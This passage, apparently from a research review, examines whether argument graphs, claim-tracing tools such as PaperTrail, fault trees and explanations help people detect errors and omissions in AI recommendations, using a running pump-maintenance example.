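The advantage did not appear on easy word puzzles, but each participant saw only one easy puzzle with wrong reasons, so this is weak evidence. The result for hard puzzles is also limited, because it rests on only four wrong arguments per person, apparently the same four for everyone in a group. The statistical model accounts for differences in people's puzzle skill, but not for some puzzles suiting a graph better than others. Four different puzzles might have produced a noticeably larger or smaller gap.

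### Why the graph failed on pictures

The graph made people worse at correcting wrong answers on both easy and hard picture puzzles. The correction rate fell by 23 points, and about half of that drop came from people who rejected the wrong answer but then chose another wrong one.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the graph and the task. A diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. In a word puzzle, each node can hold one inference and each edge can show what it depends on, so readers can follow the logic in order. In a picture puzzle, the evidence is in the shapes, and the graph turns them into abstract statements. To check that the sizes cycle through medium, small and large, the reader has to keep the grid in mind while working through the boxes. The researchers also inspected 120 graphs for right answers, and ten contained claims about fine visual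 details that nobody could reliably confirm from the image.

This explains why the graph helped little, but not fully why it was worse than text, which also describes the shapes in words. About a quarter of the people who read text with the picture puzzles also wanted marks on the pictures. The graph's shortened labels may have contributed. People spent 28 seconds on each picture puzzle with the graph and 37 seconds with text, possibly because they skimmed the labels without opening the full sentences. The experiment did not test the labels separately from the drawing, so this is conjecture.

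The researchers also suggest that the graph gave people a sense of understanding that replaced checking, and made flawed reasons seem more credible than they were. The shorter times and higher ratings fit the first explanation. The second is doubtful, because the increase in following wrong reasons was not significant, and people clearly rejected more of the right reasons, which excess credibility would not easily explain.

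They propose to fix this by putting the explanation on the picture. This could help with the pump too, because V summarises a curve in the vibration log. If a technician needs to judge the curve's shape, highlighting the relevant three weeks on the plot would probably help more than describing them in a node.

### Ratings that pointed the other way

After the last puzzle, participants rated their experience on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating for the graph minus the average for text, where the difference was significant.

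| Rating | Word puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Usability | −0.72 | not significant |
| Learning | −0.82 | not significant |
| Engagement | not significant | +0.99 |
| Helpfulness | not significant | +0.68 |
| Mental effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

People found the graph more demanding with both kinds of puzzle, but only those doing word puzzles were less satisfied with it, possibly because the graph made the AI's errors obvious and they held this against it. Among people who used the graph for word puzzles, 23% tied their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% of those who used it for picture puzzles. One participant wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." A company that chose its display by customer satisfaction would have picked the less effective format for both kinds of puzzle.

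As in the mathematics experiment, though, each person rated only one format. People also gave favorable ratings to every feature the co-design group had asked for, with averages between 5.4 and 5.7. But every graph had all of these features, so the experiment can't show which of them helped people make better decisions, or whether some hindered them.

### People who enjoy thinking hard

Participants also answered four questions about their need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. One asked whether they preferred complex problems to simple ones. On word puzzles, the graph reduced overreliance by about 20 points among people with high scores but made no reliable difference among those with low scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that a graph helps only people who are willing to put effort into reading it.

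The analysis of the full range of need-for-cognition scores, across both kinds of puzzle, suggests, however, that people who enjoy thinking may just have been readier to reject what they saw in a graph, whether it was right or wrong. For each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, the graph's effect on overreliance improved by 14 points, but its effect on wrongful rejection worsened by 7. Each person saw ten sets of right reasons and five sets of wrong ones, so these effects cancel out almost exactly. Accordingly, the analysis found no significant link between need for cognition and the graph's effect on how often people treated the reasons appropriately or corrected errors.

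### From puzzles to recommendations

Each puzzle has one right answer, and everything needed to find it is on the screen, so participants who distrust the reasons can solve the puzzle again. A technician can't settle a question about a pump bearing that way, but can draw on experience with pumps. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the task.

The researchers also picked the wrong answers at random and asked the model to write incorrect reasoning to support them. An assistant that makes its own mistake will probably choose a more tempting wrong answer and defend it more convincingly. People might find such errors harder to spot in either format, and it's unclear whether the graph would keep its advantage.

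Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any reasons. This may have made them more independent than a crew whose assistant starts by recommending that they replace the bearing.

### An earlier result with book recommendations

In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) also found that people's favorite format was not the one that served them best. They interviewed 12 people about an early graph, then redesigned it to include more of what those people wanted, such as each book's genre and author. They then asked 66 people to compare three explanations of a book recommendation: a sentence naming similar books in the reader's history, a chart showing how much each feature of the book counted, and the graph. The graph's nodes were books and its edges connected books with readers in common, so it was not an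 argument graph.

Twenty-nine people ranked the graph first, 24 ranked it second and 13 ranked it last. But people scored higher on a measure of "objective understanding" with the sentence than with the graph.

That measure is weaker than its name suggests. It recorded how strongly people agreed with three statements about why the system had chosen the book, for example that the book resembled their earlier choices. The sentence stated this reason directly, while the edges of the graph pointed to other readers. Someone who concluded from the graph that other readers' tastes mattered would have read it correctly and may therefore have scored lower.

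Delarue and colleagues let people compare the formats, but each format had different content. In Graphionale's experiment, the content was the same, but each person saw only one format. Letting each person compare both formats with the same content would better test whether people prefer the format that helps them less.

### Learning by drawing

Much of the optimism about argument maps comes from classrooms, where students usually draw the maps themselves. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which 105 first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They spent about five and a half hours a week on the exercises, and instructors commented on their drafts.

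At the end of the seminar, the students answered 2.6 more questions correctly than at the start on a logical reasoning test from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A comparison group of 56 students who had not taken the seminar gained 0.5. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduces their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5. They also wrote better essays, according to a grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar.

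Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the seminar at random. They recruited comparison students mainly from those who had wanted a place but not got one, which makes the groups more alike. More seriously, the comparison students had no special training in analysing arguments, with or without maps. The researchers acknowledge that the gains could come from the maps or from the intensive teaching.

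Mapping helped students in other classroom studies too. In 2026, Lin, Ryoo and colleagues combined 14 studies of argument mapping software in higher education. According to Fairleigh Dickinson University, where Ryoo teaches, they found improvements in critical thinking and academic writing, especially among students learning English as a foreign language. The gains were greatest when teachers used the software in focused lessons with plenty of guidance, rather than throughout a course. *Argument mapping as a pre-writing activity* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that mapping an argument before writing led to more balanced essays among 190 such language learners.

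### Reading a map that somebody else drew

People who audit an AI recommendation usually read a finished map, and the classroom evidence on reading maps is less encouraging. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2010), 400 undergraduates had ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. Those who read it as a map remembered more of it than those who read it as text, but understood it no better.

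*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three further experiments, in which both reading and drawing maps improved immediate recall. The memory test presented a statement followed by "because" or "but" and asked students to supply the reason or objection they had read. It did not test whether they could find fault with the argument. A technician could remember every node of the pump graph without noticing that the old work order is weak evidence.

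The benefit of drawing may come from having to organise the argument rather than from the diagram. Dwyer's thesis, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, reports that writing a hierarchical outline also improved recall, compared with summarising the text.

To draw a map, a student has to find the conclusion, split the text into claims, and decide what each claim supports. The Princeton students also practiced finding premises the text left unstated, which they put in boxes with dashed borders. With a machine-made graph, the model has already done this work, and it may be the same model whose reasoning the reader is supposed to check. Students can also compare their map with the original text, and they have a teacher to correct them.

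The LSAT questions in the classroom studies test whether months of practice make people better at analysing *new* arguments, not whether a map on the screen helps them find a mistake in the argument it displays. A technician who took the Princeton seminar might become better at auditing recommendations in any format, including plain text.

It might be possible to combine the two approaches. The Princeton students began with partly completed maps and filled in the blanks. An assistant could likewise leave the warrant between V and R blank and ask the technician to write it before revealing its own version. Researchers could plant errors in such graphs and compare how many errors people find in them with how many they find in finished graphs. They could also count false alarms and measure the extra time.

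## PaperTrail: marking unsupported and omitted claims

Someone has to compare a graph's statements with the source documents, whether readers get a finished graph or fill in part of it themselves. For the pump, this means opening a log and an old work order. A researcher who asks a language model to summarise four long papers may have dozens of statements to trace. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates much of this tracing. It splits both the papers and the model's answer into separate claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that lack support in the papers, and relevant claims in the papers that are missing from the answer.

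PaperTrail displays linked lists of claims and evidence rather than a drawn graph, and it has no equivalent of an ArgLLM's attack edges. In an experiment, 26 NASA researchers trusted the model less when they used PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of the model's text as they did without it.

### How the matching works

Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paper one paragraph at a time and lists the claims. It is instructed to write claims that each make a single checkable statement, stay faithful to the paragraph and make sense on their own. A smaller program then searches the same paper for evidence for each claim. It scores each sentence for similarity to the claim, where a score close to 1 means the two are about the same things, and keeps sentences that score above 0.75.

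When a user asks a question, a model with the papers in its prompt writes an ordinary answer. A second model splits the answer into claims and evidence, using the same definition of a claim.

The system then selects the paper claims most relevant to the question, and the model pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing. Finally, the system flags evidence in the answer as possibly unsupported if its similarity to the papers' evidence is below 0.55. The researchers chose this lenient threshold after trying it on five examples, partly to avoid overwhelming users with warnings.

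PaperTrail shows claims from the papers on teal cards if they appear in the answer and on red cards if the answer omits them. A bar shows what share of the relevant claims the answer covers. If the user clicks a claim in the answer, the interface grays out everything except that claim and its evidence, and highlights the matching card.

Suppose the pump's manual includes a step to check the shaft's alignment before replacing a bearing. If the assistant's answer left this out, PaperTrail could show it on a red card, and the technician wouldn't have to think of misalignment unaided. But an omission isn't always a fault. A good answer to a narrow question leaves out most of the manual, and an answer could reach full coverage by being far too long. PaperTrail also can't produce a card for a hypothesis that isn't in any source.

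### What an extraction error does to an audit

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail's claim extraction on 50 passages from each of two datasets. Recall is the share of the dataset's claims that the system found, and precision is the share of the system's claims that matched one in the dataset.

| Test set | Who identified the claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt | an older language model | 0.69 | 0.62 |
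| BioClaimDetect | people | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The precision figures are probably too low. The human annotators marked whole sentences, while PaperTrail often splits a sentence into several claims, and most of the unmatched claims the researchers inspected were valid. The recall of 0.62 is also doubtful, because the older model made mistakes. The 0.88 is more believable, but it comes from abstracts, which probably state their claims more plainly than the rest of a paper does. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so a newer model might do better.

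These figures cover only the extraction. The researchers did not measure how often the matching was correct, so we don't know what share of the "unsupported" and "omitted" marks are right. The effect on an audit also depends on the type of error.

| Error | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| The system misses a claim in a paper | A correct statement in the answer may look unsupported, or a real omission may get no red card |
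| The system distorts a claim in a paper | A false statement in the answer may appear to have support |
| The system misses a claim in the answer | The claim gets no mark, so the user has no prompt to check it |
| The system pairs two claims that differ in meaning | An unsupported statement appears to have support |

Suppose an answer makes ten correct statements, each based on one claim in the papers. At a recall of 0.88, the system would miss about one of those claims, and at 0.62 about four, so the statements based on them could look unsupported. Fewer statements may be affected in practice because papers often repeat their main claims. Users who investigate these false warnings will discover the error, but they may stop checking after a few. False reassurance is harder to discover because nothing prompts users to investigate.

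Gemini also wrote the answers in the experiment. If it misreads a passage the same way when listing the paper's claims and when answering the question, the mistakes will match and the user will see a teal card. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots, raises a similar problem, that someone who asks a chatbot to confirm a claim may be asking the system that made it.

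Similarity scores are also a poor test of support. "Vibration has risen" and "vibration has fallen" contradict each other but could easily score above 0.55 because they are about the same thing. PaperTrail matches the claims with a language model, which should catch many such reversals, but its final check on the evidence uses only similarity.

Even programs designed to check whether claims are supported give different results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two of them to check the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool. One marked 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both marked only 8.7% of the claims, while at least one marked 31.1%. Both found more unsupported claims in finance than in any other subject, so such programs may be better at showing where problems are concentrated than at counting them.

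One partial remedy is to make the model quote its source. For clinical answers, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks each quotation word for word, much as Bąba and Chudziak's program does, and uses a language model to judge whether the quotation fully supports the claim.

### Twenty-six researchers and two drafts

The participants were scientists and engineers at NASA, most of whom used language models at least weekly. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written. The first draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against possible criticism from reviewers. Participants could ask a chatbot questions about the papers while they edited. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, in random order. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the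 source passage.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | yes |
| Share of the draft retained (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | no |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | no |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | yes |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | no |
| Clicks on sources or claims | 8.3 | 12.5 | no |

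Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that PaperTrail made people more cautious without changing their behavior. Both parts of this conclusion are uncertain. Trust fell by an average of 0.54 points, but with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1. The fall may also partly reflect irritation with the interface. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question, and one participant complained that it was cluttered on a small laptop. With both interfaces, people who rated usability low also tended to report low trust in the model, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may not have separated the two.

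The lack of a change in editing is also hard to interpret. The share of text retained varied so much from person to person that the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.1. PaperTrail also marked the chatbot's answers rather than the drafts. To correct a draft, participants had to ask a relevant question, notice a problem or a useful claim in the reply, and work out what it meant for the text they were editing. A participant could find out that the chatbot was unreliable and still not know which sentence of the draft was wrong.

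The results exclude 12 of the 38 people who finished the study. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the system's features, some had typed gibberish, and others reported that slow responses had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers made the exclusions without looking at the main outcomes, so they didn't choose them to get a particular result. But the results describe only people who persisted with the tool. They leave out people who skipped the checking, whom an auditing tool needs to reach, and people who gave up because it was slow, whose experience is also evidence about the tool.

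### Editing a text is not the same as correcting it

The study measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

share retained = 1 − (word changes ÷ length of the longer text)

The number of word changes is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the edited text. The count excludes common words such as "the", and treats forms such as "optimise" and "optimised" as the same word.

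Suppose the measure counts 150 words in a draft, and one of them is a wrong number. A participant who checks the papers and corrects the number scores 0.99, which looks like almost total reliance on the model. Another participant who rephrases 40 words but leaves the wrong number in place scores 0.73, the same as the average with source links. The second participant looks more independent, even though only the first corrected the error.

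Keeping all of a draft would be the right decision if the draft were entirely correct. The researchers did not assess the edited texts, so the study can't show whether people removed unsupported claims or added important ones that the drafts had left out. Planting errors in the drafts, as in the mathematics experiment, would have made corrections easy to count.

### What checking costs

More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." This fits an account of overreliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue there that people weigh the effort of checking the AI, or of doing the task themselves, against the ease of accepting its answer.

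In a simplified version, checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and C is the cost of the check. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of errors and a needless repair costs $1,000, then a check is worth up to $80. But if the technician bears none of the cost of a needless repair and gets no credit for preventing one, even a five-minute check may not seem worth the trouble.

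Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also showed its path to the suggested exit. When a suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could spot the mistake.

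Showing the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone was hard, but not in small or medium ones. A path highlighted on the maze worked better than written directions such as "left, left, up", which worked no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent.

In an exploratory study, the researchers made the errors obvious by coloring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each. The result is encouraging for accurate error marks. The program that colored the path had the wall's exact location, though, while PaperTrail's marks come from a model that can be wrong.

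Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, suggest a related reason for the disappointing record of AI explanations. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps someone verify the answer. They reviewed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation made the answer easy to verify, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but it is less conclusive because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known.

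They also point out that verification can work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a solution, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a passage that clearly supports a claim can show that the claim is in the papers, but the lack of a match doesn't show that the claim is false. Someone still has to search the papers, and PaperTrail saves little of that work.

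Fok and Weld's example of finding the *nearest* exit is more like the pump problem. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, because people would still have to work out the distances to the others. They expect that showing the shortest path to every exit would help. Similarly, a well-sourced case for a worn bearing doesn't show that the bearing is the most likely cause.

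This account explains the NASA result fairly well. Checking was slow, and participants were unpaid volunteers editing drafts about unfamiliar papers, so an uncorrected error would have had no consequences for them. But the study didn't vary how much effort checking took or how much participants gained from it. The result could also be explained by marks that were often wrong, or by drafts that needed few corrections.

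### Sources, inconsistencies and unread explanations

Easy checks have helped with ordinary text too. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a prepared answer to each, supposedly from a model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

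| Feature of the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | rose | rose |
| Sources | rose, but less than with an explanation | fell |

When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied on wrong answers less than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. Inconsistencies are easy to check because readers can find them in the explanation itself. But the inconsistencies in the study occurred naturally, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, so other differences between the questions may account for some of the effect.

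These results suggest that the simpler interface in the NASA study already had the more useful feature, links from the chatbot's answers to their sources. PaperTrail's detailed matching could only have added to whatever benefit those links provided. The results also suggest that argument graphs without sources could mislead people, because such a graph is just another explanation, and explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

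People may not read the reasons an AI gives. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which facts had influenced the AI, as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this step. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not follow it.

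That test was harsher than it sounds because it used the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. That makes sense if they only want to know whether to change their minds, but it is a problem for auditing. A crew that already suspects the bearing will probably give the least attention to a graph that recommends replacing it.

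Taking longer didn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad either. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations held their attention longest and made switching much more likely. Among people with no experience of AI who read these texts, 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had planned to study something else and explored these patterns afterwards, so the figures for small groups are especially uncertain. The explanations listed influential facts rather than setting out an argument.

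### When sources contradict a claim

PaperTrail treats a claim as unmatched both when the papers contain nothing about it and when they contradict it. An auditor needs to know which, because they should look for more evidence in the first case and decide which source to believe in the second. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the two in its instructions to a model that checks medical claims. The model should label a claim contradicted if the evidence establishes an opposing claim, and unsupported if the evidence doesn't establish the claim.

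Under the instructions, the model must also group reports of the same trial, so that two articles about one trial don't count as independent confirmation. PaperTrail's users could face the same problem. Two of its four Mars papers came from the reference lists of the other two, so a figure that appears in several of them may come from a single source.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) builds contradiction labels into a system for making decisions from long reports. The system sets out a model's reasoning in editable steps, including the goal, the assumptions, a table that compares the options, and the consequences. For each assumption or inference, it retrieves passages from the report and labels them as strongly supporting, weakly supporting, neutral, weakly contradictory or strongly contradictory. A colored bar shows the mix of labels. If the system finds contradictory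 evidence or too little support, it fades the item and switches it off, so the item doesn't influence the next step unless the user switches it back on.

Two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. A service report that calls the pump's vibration "normal" may not contradict V, because it may date from before the three-week rise, describe the motor instead of the bearing, or use "normal" to mean below the alarm limit. Vibration can rise for three weeks and still be below that limit. The labeller therefore needs the date, the place and the definition as well as the two sentences, but these details are often lost when a program cuts a document into short claims.

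The evidence and the claim must also concern the same population. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with Marcus, an imaginary computer science student using a World Economic Forum report to choose a career. Criticality switches off an assumption about how quickly he can master technical skills, because a chart in the report seems to weakly contradict it. Marcus looks at the chart, decides that the assumption should reflect his own situation, and switches it back on. The two don't conflict, because the report draws on more than 1,000 employers in 55 economies, while the assumption is about one student, who could learn fast even if most workers learn slowly.

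However, the chart is still relevant. If most people take longer than Marcus expects, he has some reason to doubt his estimate unless he knows of a relevant difference between himself and them. An overconfident student could use the same override to dismiss a useful warning. A label such as "evidence about other people" would help Marcus more than "weak contradiction", because it would prompt him to ask whether he differs from them in a relevant way.

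In an experiment, thirteen people each made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, using documents both times, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who did not know which system a person had used judged the Criticality rationales to be better, and participants often preferred Criticality. But a better rationale isn't necessarily a better decision, especially when the system also writes a summary of the evidence and trade-offs. The two systems also differed in so many ways that we can't tell from this experiment whether the contradiction labels helped.

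The default settings deserve a separate test. In a display like PaperTrail's, a wrong contradiction label would add one more card to check, but in Criticality it can remove a sound assumption from all later steps unless the user notices. The penalty for too little support could also hide a good idea. If a technician added the misaligned shaft as a possible cause and the manuals didn't mention alignment, Criticality would presumably switch that idea off, even though the manuals would give no evidence that the shaft was aligned.

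## Pruned fault trees and omitted steps: noticing what is absent

PaperTrail can mark an omission because it can compare the answer with the source papers. When a possible cause appears in no source, readers have to notice its absence on their own. Some of the best evidence on whether they notice comes from 1970s experiments about cars that won't start.

Those experiments used fault trees, diagrams with an unwanted event at the top and branches below for its possible causes, which divide into more specific causes. The branches hold possible causes rather than reasons for believing in one of them, so a fault tree isn't an argument graph. But it suits the study of missing hypotheses because an experimenter can remove one hypothesis by cutting off a branch, without changing the rest of the diagram.

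### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the study's instructions and main results. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

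Students imagined 100 occasions on which a car's failure to start delayed a trip by at least a minute, and estimated how many of those delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition and 5.1% to mischief, a total of 39.0%. They attributed another 7.8% to "all other problems". When the tree lacked those three branches, the share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%.

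| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if readers allow for the missing branches | "Other" if readers forget them | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 9.7% | 21.5% |

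(The full-tree figures come from 93 students and 13 mechanics.)

The figures for forgetting come from deleting the missing branches from the full-tree estimates and scaling up the rest until they total 100%. The 29 students' answers match these figures to within about a percentage point on every branch, so on average they answered almost as if starters and ignitions never failed. For example, the calculation predicts that the battery's share would rise from 26.4% to 43.2%, which is exactly what happened.

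The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but in a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased by a pruned tree, although they still didn't fully allow for what was missing.

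A second study by Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the result with students. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. So a missing branch can direct suspicion to the wrong part and also make the whole system look more reliable.

### Why "other" stays small

The low estimates have at least three plausible explanations. One is availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues found, for instance, that people judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. When a diagram mentions batteries but omits the ignition, readers can easily imagine battery trouble but get no help imagining ignition trouble.

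Another possible reason is that it can be unclear where a cause belongs. If there is no ignition branch, someone who thinks of faulty wiring may put it under "battery", so the visible branches include causes that the full tree would place elsewhere.

The remaining explanation is credibility, which would make readers' small estimates for "other" more reasonable. They may assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and included all the important causes, leaving only unusual ones for "other".

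Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether credibility, availability, and ambiguity explain why people underestimate causes omitted from a fault tree. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, separately observed which causes people could think of, and examined how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and ambiguity made the problem worse wherever the tree's designers could not eliminate it. People had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

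This weakens the case for the easiest remedy, a notice that the diagram may be incomplete. A notice could help readers who trust the author too much. But if readers can't think of other causes, it makes them suspicious without telling them what might be missing. The warning in the 1978 instructions evidently did not prevent the effect. Still, the author's credibility might matter more when readers believe the author is an AI system that has read every pump manual.

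### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same thing, but the longer description tends to seem more probable. If H is one hypothesis and A is its alternative, then

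judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Splitting a description into named parts, which the theory calls unpacking, generally increases its support. The parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or just draw attention to ones they already knew about.

Suppose a technician assigns a support of 6 to "the bearing is worn" and 3 to "something else is wrong". The judged probability of a worn bearing is 6/9, or 67%. If the second option instead reads "the shaft is misaligned, the mounting is loose, or something else is wrong", and its support rises to 6, the judged probability of a worn bearing falls to 50%, although the technician has learned nothing new about the pump. Unpacking "the bearing is worn" into several kinds of wear would instead raise the probability.

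Fischhoff and colleagues had similarly found that a branch of a fault tree seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, whereas adding detail to the tree had only small effects. An argument graph with three boxes for kinds of bearing wear and one for everything else might therefore make the bearing seem more likely to be the cause before anyone considers the evidence. Adding *reasons* to suspect the bearing is different, because a vibration log, for example, is evidence of wear rather than a kind of wear.

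The theory has exceptions. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities should total 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues report totals above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

Support theory also casts some doubt on the standard for how high the estimate for "other" should have been in the car experiment. That standard comes from people who saw the ignition and the starter named, which may have inflated their estimates for both. Students with pruned trees may have neglected the missing causes while students with the full tree exaggerated them. Comparing the groups shows that the estimates depend on the diagram, but records of real breakdowns are needed to show whose estimates were closer to the truth.

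### Doctors with short and long lists

Experts do better in some settings. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". For the other half, the list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

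Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Doctors who saw the long list gave the same set of possibilities 69%, and gave gastroenteritis only 16%, compared with 31% on the short list. The short list misled the doctors, but they allowed for much more of what was missing than the students did with the cars. Perhaps the omission was obvious to them because pain in that spot is a textbook sign of appendicitis.

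These were plain lists, so people can discount unnamed possibilities even without a diagram. The effect also appears when nobody could have forgotten the alternatives. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Every doctor knows that a patient may live for five years or for fifteen, so drawing attention to one outcome seems to have been enough to raise the estimate of its probability.

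When medical students judged the same patient's chance of either surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, their estimates averaged 78% for survival and 21% for death, which add up to almost exactly 100%. This is evidence against the idea that people exaggerate whatever an experimenter asks about. When there are only two possibilities, naming one leaves little doubt about what the other is.

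The wording of the list affected treatment too. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, such as an infection inside the skull, 32% did. The experiment doesn't show which group was right, because the patient was fictional and unnecessary scans have drawbacks too.

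### Steps that go missing from a model's explanation

People often miss omitted steps as well, even though an omitted step, unlike a missing hypothesis, leaves a gap in the argument itself.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one explanation each. In ordinary text, each explanation gave a model's reasoning about whether the behavior in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations sound and altered the others by omitting a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

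| Planted error | Said there was an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) | Missed the error and still gave a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

(A high rating means at least 5 for agreement or trust.)

Since 15.5% of people objected to sound explanations, some of the 39.4% who objected when a step was omitted presumably did so for other reasons. Treating each group as a single reviewer gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7 for omitted steps, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for inventions. Participants didn't have to say what was wrong, so these figures don't show whether they could identify the error.

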